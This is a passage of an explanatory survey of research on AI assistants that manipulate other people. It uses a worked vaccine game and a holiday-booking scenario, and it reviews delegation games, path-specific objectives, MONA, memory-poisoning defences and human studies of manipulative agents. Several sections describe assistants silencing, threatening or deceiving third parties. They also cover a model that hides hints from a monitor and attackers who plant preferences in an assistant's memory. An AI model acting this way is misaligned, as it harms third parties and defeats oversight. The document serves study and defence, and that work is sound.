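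Developers have long used something like an extreme version of the prior, with ε set to zero. Early reward models learned one reward function for all users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) says this collapses differing preferences into a generic reward. *PAFO* (2026) adds that even a personalised reward model tends to learn what the majority prefers if it is trained on everyone's data together. People with unusual preferences lose most, and the prior is also most wrong about them.

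### When Tom's assistant holds it too

So far only Marta's assistant has held the prior that people want similar things, but Ward and colleagues describe it as an assumption for agents in general. Since the players in the online version see each other's actions, Tom's assistant hears Marta name her favourite type. If it holds the same prior, it can use her answer as evidence about what Tom wants.

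If Tom says nothing, his assistant now makes 90 doses of Marta's favourite, as its best guess at his, instead of a mixed batch. If the prior is true, this is nearly always what he wanted, and both assistants do almost as well without his feedback as with it. Marta then loses only 0.19 on average by silencing Tom, compared with 17.5 when his assistant ignored her. The published explanation now accounts for all of this small deterrent, because the whole 0.19 comes from lost information.

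If the prior is false, it makes Tom more vulnerable. Suppose his assistant uses the prior, but the manipulator correctly treats his and Marta's preferences as unrelated. When Tom speaks, his assistant makes a mixed batch whenever he and Marta disagree, so its batch is worth 58.75 to her on average. When he is silent, it makes her favourite, which is worth 67.5. The manipulator therefore gains 8.75 by silencing Tom, compared with 5 when his assistant had no prior, and Tom loses 13.75.

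With θ_M = 0.8 and θ_T = 0.3, Tom's assistant responds to his silence by making 90 doses of type 1, worth 27 to him. An assistant without the prior would have made a mixed batch worth 50. A developer who adopts the prior therefore makes its assistants less likely to manipulate others, but may expose their users to manipulation by assistants from developers who don't adopt it.

### Whether designers would choose it

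Ward and colleagues argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the prior because assistants that learn from more people learn more about their reward and so achieve more of it. The online version adds an important condition, "if it is indeed correct".

Suppose neither assistant interferes with anyone, and a designer must decide whether Marta's assistant should use Tom's answer. If the prior is true with ε at 1/18, using the answer gains her 0.09 on average. If the two people's preferences are unrelated, it loses her 8.75, so the designer should use it only if about 99% sure of the prior. But if Marta is a new user who has said nothing, Tom's answer gains her 17.4 when the prior is true and loses her only 5 when it is false, so 23% confidence would be enough. The selfish argument is therefore much stronger for new users than for those whose assistants already know them.

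Experiments with new users support this. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) simulated students who arrived one after another. Each student asked a tutor 24 questions and chose between two styles of answer every time. The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of the best the system could have shown. This shortfall was 23–26% smaller when the system started with expectations learned from earlier students than when it learned about each student from scratch. Language models played the students, so the size of the benefit for real people is uncertain.

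The successful system, however, learned how widely students varied instead of assuming they were alike. When the researchers replaced this with a single narrow type of student, the shortfall rose by 9–30%. In a separate simulation where users had nothing in common, learning from others made results 13% worse than learning about each user alone. Puech and colleagues largely avoided this loss by adding a check that used information from other users only after that information had proved better at predicting earlier users' choices.

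A designer rarely knows how similar people are, so a fixed number such as 1/18 is hard to justify on selfish grounds. *Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies almost the same assumption. In its example, several robots each learn which mental exercises suit one person with dementia, and any two people's average responses to an exercise differ by at most ε. If the robots know ε, and it is small compared with the differences between good and bad exercises, sharing data can divide their combined losses by nearly the number of robots. In simulations where 20 learners wrongly treated everyone as identical, the losses could keep growing at an almost constant rate.

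If the robots don't know ε, then in a large class of cases a method that is safe for every possible population can gain little from sharing. *Thompson Sampling for Robust Transfer in Multi-Task Bandits* (2022), which builds on this work, concludes that "not much can be done" about this.

Designers acting in their own interest would be more likely to use similarity between people where they have evidence of it. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) assumes that people in the same group have similar reward functions, and finds that human participants can use evidence of such similarities to judge whether a stranger is worth copying. *STARK* (2026), a design for personalised agents, passes what it learns about one user to others who behave similarly.

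This would make assistants more accurate but would also remove much of the protection the shared value prior was meant to provide. Marta's assistant would learn from people who resembled her and have little reason to silence them. It would also recognise that Tom, with θ_T at 0.3, did not resemble her, and it gains the most by silencing him.

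## 2022 to 2024: manipulators that serve their own user well

Marta's assistant does not act against her interests. In Ward and colleagues' vaccine game, each assistant has the same reward function as its user, and silencing Tom raises Marta's average reward by 5. Training her assistant to serve her more faithfully would therefore not stop it from manipulating Tom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which answers common criticisms of assistance games, acknowledges that deception may arise when more people and AIs are involved.

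Research published between 2022 and 2024 offers a way to describe this failure and a way to remove the incentive behind it.

### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which people, called principals, hand their decisions to AI agents that deal with one another. It distinguishes control failures, in which an agent does not act as its principal would want, from cooperation failures, in which the agents work badly together even if each one serves its principal.

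In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a road along the beach. The cars' own scores differ from what the routes are worth to the passengers.

| First car | Second car | Cars' scores | Value to passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Autobahn | Beach | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Beach | Autobahn | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Beach | Beach | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

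Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 5 in total. They could have had 10 if the first car had taken the beach route, which its passenger prefers. This is a control failure because, if each car's scores matched its passenger's preferences, neither car would gain by switching away from that better outcome.

Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to prove that perfect control is not enough in general for principals to do well. In this game, each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the principals of two loyal and competent agents might average 0.01 when 0.99 was available, and other payoffs make the gap wider.

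They use four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- individual alignment: how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's, where 1 means identical and 0 means opposite
- individual capability: how close an agent comes to the best response to what the others are doing
- collective alignment: how similar the agents' preferences are to one another
- collective capability: how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible result the agents close by working together.

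The payoffs are shifted and rescaled before preferences are compared, so their overall level and scale don't affect the result. In the driving example, individual alignment is 1/3 for the first car and 5/6 for the second.

Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose, compared with the best average payoff open to them. The loss is at most

(4K/n) Σ m_i (1 − IA_i) + r[(w_0 − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w_max − w_0)] + R.

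The first term is the loss from agents whose goals don't match their principals' goals. Here n is the number of principals, IA_i is agent i's individual alignment, m_i reflects how strongly its principal's payoff varies between outcomes, and K is a constant.

The second term is the loss from agents playing badly. Here w_max is the agents' highest possible average payoff, w_0 is their lowest in any equilibrium if they make no mistakes, and w_ε is their lowest given the mistakes they make. CC is collective capability, and r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. The remainder, R, arises when the agents' payoffs give some principals more weight than others, and is zero if all the agents have the same preferences. A separate result on collective alignment limits how far the best possible outcome can fall short of everyone getting their favourite outcome.

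To test this, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They held three measures at 0.9, varied the fourth, and averaged over 25 games at each step. The principals' payoff rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, since coordinating is easy in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limits became looser. In a separate test on 100 random games of various sizes, alignment was far easier to estimate than capability from observed play, because an observer who sees only agents of fixed ability may never see better and worse results for comparison.

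### Where this manipulation fits

Sourbut and colleagues do not discuss the vaccine game, but their measures can be applied to it. The calculation below uses the version from the game's experiments, with θ_M = 0.8 and θ_T = 0.3, and leaves out the option to destroy the vaccines.

If each assistant's goals exactly match its user's, individual alignment is 1 for both, but collective alignment is only about 0.05 because the batches that suit Marta are mostly bad for Tom. The manipulation therefore begins as a cooperation failure.

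It ends as something that looks like a control failure on Tom's side. The next table treats the learned reward as his assistant's preferences.

| What Tom says | His assistant's estimate of θ_T | Its alignment with Tom |
|---|---|---|
| He names type 2, his favourite | 1/4 | 0.98 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| He names type 1 under threat, and it believes him | 3/4 | 0.01 |

An auditor who checked only how well each assistant served its own user would pass Marta's and fail Tom's, even though Marta's caused the trouble. Some recent work still measures only this half of the problem. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), for example, describes an agency cost that arises when an agent's objective differs from the welfare of the person it acts for. Marta's assistant creates no agency cost for her under that definition.

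Delegation games cannot represent the manipulation itself, because only the agents act. Tom makes no statement in such a game, so Marta's assistant has nothing to influence. Sourbut and colleagues leave games in which principals also act for future work.

Their use of average welfare also has an awkward consequence. On average, Tom loses more from being silenced than Marta gains, so two assistants that maximised the combined payoff would normally leave him alone. But when θ_M = 0.8 and θ_T = 0.3, Marta gains 32 and Tom loses 13, so two perfectly cooperative assistants would have a reason to silence him.

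### Giving an agent no credit for its influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) directly targets the incentive to manipulate. It deals with "delicate states", which are parts of the world for which it is hard to write a good reward and which an agent could easily harm by deliberate interference. A person's political beliefs might be one. The method lets an agent affect such a state but gives it no credit for rewards it earns by doing so.

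1. The designer chooses the delicate variable, Z, and a default action or policy.
2. The designer estimates what value Z would take under the default.
3. For each action the agent might take, the designer works out the reward with Z held at that value, while everything else responds to the action as usual.
4. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest result.

In symbols, the agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z_d), where a is its action and Z_d is the value Z would have had under the default d. An ordinary agent maximises U(a, Z_a), where its action also determines Z.

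In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designer holds the person's position fixed at "on the path", so the short route counts as blocked even if the agent pushes the person away. The agent therefore takes the long route.

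The agent can still respond to events. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by mistake and then used the short route. Its average reward was 1.43.

The counterfactual goals that Armstrong and colleagues proposed for agents that steer their own learning are a special case of this method. Here the designer would apply the idea to a third party's agent, whereas the original goals did not protect a learner from third parties.

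### The vaccine game with Tom's answer held fixed

In the vaccine game, the natural choice for Z is what Tom says, and the natural default is that Marta's assistant leaves him alone, in which case he names his favourite. The following figures come from the reconstructed payoffs, not from Farquhar and colleagues.

Suppose again that θ_M = 0.8 and θ_T = 0.3. Marta's total is 90 if Tom speaks and 122 if her assistant poisons him so that he says nothing. But her assistant's objective treats his answer as fixed at "type 2", so the total still counts as 90 and the assistant gains nothing by poisoning him. The table gives averages over all preferences.

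| What Marta's assistant does | Marta's actual reward | Reward with Tom's answer held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Tom alone | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Poisons Tom, who says nothing | 117.5 | 112.5 |
| Threatens to destroy everything if Tom speaks | 117.5 | 0 |
| Threatens Tom's assistant instead | 135 | 135 |

Poisoning Tom now scores the same as leaving him alone, so any small drawback or risk makes poisoning the worse choice. Threatening him scores much lower, because Tom always speaks when his answer is held fixed, and an assistant that has committed to the threat must then destroy the vaccines.

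The last row shows a gap. If Marta's assistant forces Tom's assistant to make her favourite type, Marta's assistant gets full credit because the influence doesn't pass through anything Tom says. To prevent this, the designer would also have to hold the batch from Tom's assistant fixed.

### What the limit costs

A designer needs a causal model that includes what Tom would have said if left alone. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate this: simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freeze the variable at its present value. Experiments alone can't determine the exact quantity except for effects that take a single step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. But even a poor estimate removes the incentive to manipulate Tom, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. For example, if the designer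 wrongly assumed that Tom would name type 1, the agent would still gain nothing by poisoning him.

A path-specific objective does not stop an agent from influencing people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues trained simulated recommender systems on users who were assumed to grow more interested in whatever they saw. All three kinds of estimate slowed the change in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. The method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. It also would not have stopped Marta's assistant from posting the exaggerated complaint to get a refund.

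Carroll and colleagues (2024), in their work on influenceable preferences, define influence incentives more broadly than control incentives, because an agent rewarded only for acting randomly may change what people want without having a control incentive to do so. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs while trying to improve that person's well-being. A similar limit on how an assistant affects strangers would cover accidental influence as well as deliberate manipulation.

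Path-specific objectives also remove useful influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested them in two small games. In the first, an agent is strong 90% of the time and wants to avoid an attack. It gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Without a path-specific objective, the agent always defended, so its opponent never learned when it was weak. With one, it retreated when weak. Under the published payoffs, this honesty lowers its average score only from 2.9 to 2.8.

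In the second game, the agent could earn reward only by telling another player which of three numbers to bet on. The path-specific objective removed all credit for doing so, and the agent learned nothing. Marta's assistant would likewise get no credit for truthfully warning Tom about algae.

Sahbane and colleagues therefore tried a "shield", a check during training that rejects deceptive policies and falls back on a safe one. It produced the best honest policy in both games. The shield might block the lie about the lake and allow the warning, but it would not stop an open threat, which deceives nobody. It also needs a safe policy to start from, and the version they tested checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games.

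A later method does not require choosing a delicate variable. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step would be later. They prove that such an agent has no control incentive over anything after its current step.

In one test, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each one from its summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor missed the hints. Training with MONA did not teach the model to do this.

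MONA would restrain Marta's assistant only if the overseer disapproved of silencing Tom. An overseer who considered only Marta's interests might well approve, since the plan is easy to understand and benefits her. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces another of the experiments, suggests testing the method on recommenders that slowly shift users' preferences. It describes the main difficulty as building an approval signal that reflects real value to the user.

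### Who has a reason to install it

If a developer gives Marta's assistant a path-specific objective, Marta loses her average gain of 5. Unlike the shared value prior, this objective doesn't help the assistant learn about its user, so the developer gets nothing in return.

The developer faces a prisoner's dilemma if each assistant can silence the other person. The table shows the reconstructed game extended to that case.

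| | Average for Marta | Average for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither assistant silences anyone | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Only Marta's assistant does | 117.5 | 95 |
| Only Tom's assistant does | 95 | 117.5 |
| Both do | 100 | 100 |

Each assistant gets its own user 5 more by silencing the other person, whatever the other assistant does. But if a limit bound both assistants, each user would get 112.5 instead of 100.

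None of the main papers says who should impose such a limit. Sourbut and colleagues don't analyse how principals respond to one another's choice of agents, so their results don't show whether Marta would pick a restrained assistant. When Shah criticised the shared value prior, Ward replied that agents in a world with many powers would have incentives to manipulate each other, and that this was hard to prevent.

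In their 2025 paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues say developers probably don't need the method for today's systems. They recommend more monitoring first, because MONA usually reduces reward and current risks are limited, and present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems.

The 2022 paper on path-specific objectives comes closest to describing a role for regulators. Farquhar and colleagues note that the law may forbid rewarding an agent for influencing certain things. Their example is the price of an asset, because deliberately influencing it may count as market manipulation.

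## Since 2022: learning from feedback that may have been manipulated

Shared value priors and path-specific objectives restrain the manipulator, but Tom can't count on Marta's developer to use either. His own assistant therefore has to determine how much to trust what he says, given that somebody may have influenced him.

### When behaviour reveals nothing

In the online version of their 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues proved a theorem about the worst case. Let T be the target, R_T the target's reward function, and m(T) the policy that an observer sees the target follow. The theorem makes two assumptions:

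1. The manipulator can make the target follow any policy.
2. The manipulator's choice does not depend on who the target is, so m(T) is the same for every T.

An observer then learns nothing about R_T from the target's behaviour. By the first assumption, the observer sees m(T). By the second, m(T) would be the same for a different target, including one who differed only in R_T, so the observer would have seen the same behaviour whatever the target wanted.

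In the vaccine game, a manipulator that makes every target say "type 1" satisfies both assumptions. Tom says "type 1" whether θ_T is 0.3 or 0.9, so his assistant's average estimate of θ_T, which was 1/2 before he spoke, should still be 1/2 afterwards.

Ward and colleagues describe the second assumption as indifference about which targets end up with which behaviour, but the proof also requires the manipulator's choice to be unrelated to what the target wants. An indifferent manipulator might still make timid people say one thing and stubborn people another because that was easier. If Marta's assistant makes Tom name her favourite type, and people's preferences are similar, his forced answer is evidence of what he wants because it reveals what she wants.

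The theorem resembles an older result from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which showed that behaviour can't reveal what people want unless the observer assumes something about how they turn wants into actions. The paper calls this link a planner. An "indifferent" planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is, so every reward function fits what the observer sees. The behaviour also fits a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always fails to get it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because these odd ones are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. Observers normally dismiss the indifferent planner by assuming that people are roughly sensible, but it describes Tom accurately if a manipulator satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

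### How far to believe "type 1"

Ward and colleagues add that the loss may be smaller in practice, because a manipulator may not have full control. They also point out that information is lost even when nobody has been manipulated, if the observer doesn't know that. The following calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much information is lost to this uncertainty.

Suppose that somebody makes Tom say "type 1" with probability q, and that otherwise he names his real favourite. He is equally likely to prefer either type. If he prefers type 1, he says so in any case. If he prefers type 2, he says "type 1" only when somebody makes him. His assistant therefore hears "type 1" with probability 1/2 + q/2, and

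P(Tom prefers type 1 | he says "type 1") = (1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1/(1 + q).

If he says "type 2", his assistant can be certain that he means it, because nobody would have made him say that.

With the payoffs of the reconstructed vaccine game, θ_T averages 3/4 among people who prefer type 1 and 1/4 among those who prefer type 2. After hearing "type 1", the assistant's average estimate is

(3 + q) / (4(1 + q)).

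Making 90 doses of type 1 beats a mixed batch if this estimate is above 5/9, which is true as long as q is below 7/11, or about 64%.

| q | Chance that Tom prefers type 1 | Value to him of 90 doses of type 1 | What his assistant should make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67.5 | 90 of type 1 |
| 1/4 | 80% | 58.5 | 90 of type 1 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 52.5 | 90 of type 1 |
| 7/11 | 61% | 50 | Either |
| 3/4 | 57% | 48.2 | 50 of each |
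| 1 | 50% | 45 | 50 of each |

This agrees with the earlier threshold of 7/9 for an assistant that suspects a threat. If the chance of manipulation is 7/11 before Tom speaks, it rises to 7/9 once he says what a manipulator would want him to say.

Uncertainty thus removes information gradually, and removes all of it only when q reaches 1. But it can do harm even when there is no manipulator. Suppose nobody has approached Tom, but his assistant thinks that q is 3/4. When he honestly says "type 1", the assistant makes a mixed batch worth 50 to him instead of 90 doses worth 67.5 on average. Marta gains 5 on average from this, as much as she would have gained from his silence. A convincing rumour that people like Tom receive threats could therefore benefit her as much as an actual threat.

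### When the assistant knows the pattern

Ward and colleagues state, as a corollary of their theorem, that behaviour becomes informative again if the manipulator treats targets differently and the observer knows how. Their example is a manipulator that finds it easier to push certain people into certain behaviours.

In an extreme case, a manipulator makes everybody name the type they like less. If the assistant knows this, it can reverse every answer without losing any information. But if it believes this when people are actually naming the type they prefer, it will get every preference backwards, and nothing Tom says about vaccines will correct the mistake.

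Learning from several people can make this easier, though Tom's assistant has only Tom's feedback. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a system that learns a reward function from several experts while estimating how far to trust each one. In principle, the system could settle on either the true ranking or its reverse, but a reliable majority among the experts moves it towards the true one.

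Learning from a deceived user is a similar problem, in which the assistant needs to know what the user believes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who rate an AI's work but see only part of it. In one example, an assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation, and the user gives it a good rating because nothing seems to have gone wrong. If the learning method accounts for the user's beliefs, the ratings are sometimes enough to determine what the user wants, but in other cases no number of ratings is enough.

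Tom's request for the hills is ambiguous in this way. If his assistant knows he thinks the lake is closed to swimmers, it can conclude that he prefers the hills to a lakeside week without swimming. That would be true whether he is a keen swimmer or has always liked hills better. The assistant needs other evidence, such as his earlier holidays, to tell which.

### A change of mind or a planted one

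Outside such examples, an assistant has to work out for itself which statements to trust. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, September 2026) studies this problem for assistants with a lasting memory. Suppose an assistant has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations, and then reads that the user wants short summaries with no code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be joking. An attacker may also have planted the sentence in a document the assistant retrieved, which would be memory poisoning.

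Simple defences look at two clues: how long ago anything last confirmed the old belief, and which channel the new claim came through, such as the user's own messages or a shared file. Hossain and colleagues proved a limit on every rule that uses only these clues. Against the worst attacker,

(rate of accepting planted claims) + (rate of rejecting genuine ones) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ measures how different genuine and planted claims look, judged by the two clues alone, when the attacker has made them as similar as possible. It is 0 if the clues give no help in telling them apart and 1 if the clues are always enough. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probability that a genuine claim fits some description and the probability that a planted one does.

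The limit holds because the rate of rejecting genuine claims is 1 minus the rate of accepting them. The two error rates therefore add up to 1 minus the gap between the acceptance rates for genuine and planted claims, and that gap can't be larger than δ. For example, suppose timing doesn't help, and 90% of genuine claims but only 60% of planted ones arrive in the user's own messages. Then δ is 0.3. A rule that trusts only the user's messages accepts 60% of planted claims and rejects 10% of genuine ones, for a total of 0.7, and no rule based on these clues can do better.

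Hossain and colleagues estimated the distance for one particular attacker by comparing 480 pairs of genuine and planted cases that were alike in other ways. The distance was 0.34, so the errors had to add up to at least 0.66. A filter that accepted only claims from the user's own messages accepted 20.8% of planted claims and rejected 45.6% of genuine ones, for a total of 0.664, almost exactly the minimum. A separate classifier that used the whole history had errors adding up to about 0.33, below that minimum, because it had extra information, such as whether the user had changed their mind in the same way before.

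The bound and Ward and colleagues' theorem concern different questions. The theorem is about what a target wants, and the bound is about whether a statement is genuine. An assistant may be unable to answer one question and still do well on the other:

- When Tom says "type 1" in the calculation above, a forced statement looks exactly like an honest one, so δ is 0. His assistant should still act on the statement if q is below 7/11, because most such statements then come from people who mean them.
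- If Marta's assistant threatens Tom into silence and his own assistant knows it, there is nothing left to detect. His assistant still doesn't know which vaccine he wants.

### The gate, the quarantine and the results

CAPTURE, the system that Hossain and colleagues built, uses more than the two clues. It handles each new message or document in four steps.

1. A small language model extracts any claim about the user's preferences, along with where it applies and how long it is likely to last. About seven in ten messages and documents contain no such claim.
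2. A "gate", which is a neural network that keeps a running estimate of the user's state, assigns probabilities to six actions: keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to certain contexts, replace it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user.
3. If no action stands out clearly enough, the assistant asks. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold so that this would happen at most once in twelve interactions.
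4. A quarantined claim stays in memory, but the assistant can't use it in answers. If nothing corroborates it within about two weeks, the system removes it.

The gate allows a long-standing belief to be replaced only when it has high confidence in two messages from the user in separate sessions, or three in the same session. This also slows updates when the user has honestly changed their mind.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on D-PREFGUARD, their own benchmark of simulated conversations with users whose preferences may change. They used 480 episodes from 96 simulated users and counted an attack as successful only if the assistant's answers later followed the planted preference.

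| Method | Successful attacks | Genuine updates followed | Successful attacks by an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% | Not tested |
| Replaces an old belief whenever a new claim contradicts it | 34.8% | 81.5% | 37.2% |
| Filters by source | 20.0% | 74.1% | 22.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 24.7% |

Against ordinary attacks, CAPTURE was safer than the source filter and better at following real changes. A more conventional neural network trained on the same labelled examples came close, with 15.9% and 82.1% on these two measures. Much of the improvement over the simple rules therefore comes from training on such examples rather than from CAPTURE's particular design.

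The adaptive attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's trained network. It wrote 32 versions of each planted claim and used the one the copy was most likely to accept. This more than doubled the attack's success rate and left CAPTURE no safer than the source filter, although CAPTURE still followed more genuine updates. Attacks by twelve outside testers who knew nothing about the design succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the filter.

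These users were simulated. Hossain and colleagues also collected two to three weeks of conversations from 40 real people and afterwards planted claims in the records. The attacks succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE and 15% against the source filter, with wide margins of error.

### When planted text arrives as the user's own words

One kind of attack in the benchmark most resembles what happened to Tom. The attacker plants a claim in an outside document, and the user later pastes a passage containing the claim into the conversation, so the attacker's claim appears in the user's own message.

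| Method | Attack succeeds from a retrieved document | Attack succeeds when the user pastes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Filters by source | 4.8% | 43.6% |
| CAPTURE | 7.0% | 17.5% |

The filter is slightly better than CAPTURE at stopping claims in retrieved documents, but it fails badly when the user passes those claims on. CAPTURE handles these cases better because it also compares the claim with the user's history. Even so, about half of the successful attacks on CAPTURE use pasted text, and the adaptive attacker raised the success rate for pasted text to 38.1%.

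A developer could label pasted passages as a separate source, but that would not help if the user retyped or paraphrased the claim.

Tom's case goes a step further than pasting, because he asks for the hills in a sentence he wrote himself. Hossain and colleagues define a claim as genuine if the user's intended preference has really changed and the user expresses or confirms it. Tom does intend to go to the hills and would confirm it. By that definition, even a perfect gate might well accept his request as genuine, because his belief about the lake has changed and he still wants to swim. CAPTURE is designed to find preferences that somebody else wrote, but in Tom's case the other person only caused the request.

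Quarantine wouldn't help him much either, because he would sincerely repeat his request and so corroborate it. Repetition also helps ordinary attackers. About a fifth of the successful attacks on CAPTURE repeatedly assert a small change over many turns, which looks much like a person gradually changing their mind.

### When it helps to ask

Asking the user a question can get around the limit on the two clues because the answer adds new information. Suppose a mistake has a penalty of 1, asking has a penalty of κ, and the answer is wrong with probability ε. Hossain and colleagues proved that asking lowers the expected penalty if κ + ε is smaller than the assistant's chance of making a mistake without asking. For example, if κ is 0.1 and ε is 0.08, the assistant should ask whenever that chance is above 0.18.

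In Hossain and colleagues' tests, asking the user questions helped moderately. Without the questions, attacks on CAPTURE succeeded more often, by 5 percentage points, and the share of genuine updates it followed fell by 3.6 points. But the proof and the tests both assume that the attacker can't corrupt the user's answer. The simulated users answered from their real preferences, with 92% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their argument is partly circular, since they define a genuine change partly by what the user confirms.

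The assumption is reasonable for pasted text, and a user who doesn't endorse a passage they pasted can tell the assistant so. Even then, the wording matters, because people sometimes accept a preference that someone else has attributed to them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choices. On 200 occasions, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They did not report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

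These people were judging unfamiliar text and had little at stake, so Tom would probably notice if his assistant told him he hated swimming. Even so, "Would you rather have the lake or the hills?" is a safer question than "You prefer the hills now, don't you?" Wu also cites earlier experiments in which such swaps changed people's later choices, so a leading question might help turn a planted preference into a real one.

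If Tom has been deceived, even a neutral question about which cottage he wants will get the same answer, so his assistant needs to ask why. He will say that the lake is closed to swimmers, and the assistant can check that on the lake's website. It should then show him what it found, since he is unlikely to discover the lie on his own. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with an assistant that attackers had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. They faced a harder test than Tom does, because the deception came from an assistant they trusted. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. Tom's assistant could do both by saying, "The lake's website says swimming is allowed. Do you still want the hills?"

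If Tom is under threat, asking him a second time helps only if a manipulator who controls his first answer might not control his second. Suppose q is 3/4 and Tom says "type 1" twice. If the manipulator has a separate 3/4 chance of controlling each answer, the probability that Tom really prefers type 1 rises from 57% to 1/(1 + q²), or 64%, and his assistant should make 90 doses of type 1. If a manipulator who controls the first answer also controls all later ones, the probability stays at 57%, however often the assistant asks.

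Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when a learner can recover from corrupted feedback. It can't if any feedback might be corrupt in any way, but it can if it gets feedback in at least one setting that it knows to be safe. It can also use a majority vote if the number of settings is more than twice the number that could be corrupt, so three are enough if at most one is corrupt. They mainly had faulty sensors in mind. A sensor that fails in the shower may work in the kitchen, but a threat can affect Tom's feedback in every room. In the online version of the vaccine game, every player also sees what the others do, so his assistant can't ask him in private.

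## Tests with language-model agents and cases from deployed assistants

Marta's assistant gets her the lake cottage only if two steps work. Its message has to change what Tom asks for, and Tom's request has to change what his assistant learns and books. Researchers have tested these steps separately, mostly with language models, and Microsoft security staff have found companies trying a cruder version of this manipulation on real users.

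### Changing what a person chooses

The step from message to request is the best studied. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions with an AI agent's help. Some decisions were about money, such as which product to buy, and others were about emotions, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated the options before and after talking with the agent.

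People talked to one of three agents. The neutral agent tried to help them. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option. The strategy-enhanced agent also had a hidden goal, and was given a set of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Agent | Switched to a harmful option (money) | Switched to the best option (money) | Switched to a harmful option (emotions) | Switched to the best option (emotions) |
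|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Strategy-enhanced | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract says harmful switches in money decisions were 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the manipulative one, but only the figures in the table fit the paper's reported effect sizes. The hidden goal made harmful choices much more common by either set of figures. Most people still thought they had received good advice. In the money decisions, 87% of those who talked to the manipulative agent found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive, although the researchers didn't ask about this directly.

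The psychological tactics added almost nothing. If that holds more widely, Marta's assistant could change Tom's request without any special skill in manipulation, as long as it had a reason to.

These decisions had no real consequences, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, divided a sum of money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. A control group read cards that mostly argued for one side. Everyone else talked to a model with a covert goal of persuading them to take one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. In the other,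 they told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

In the finance task, both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did, and more people then staked part of a small bonus on their decision. In the public policy task, both versions changed more views than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate money. The effects were weakest in the health task, where the model without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had.

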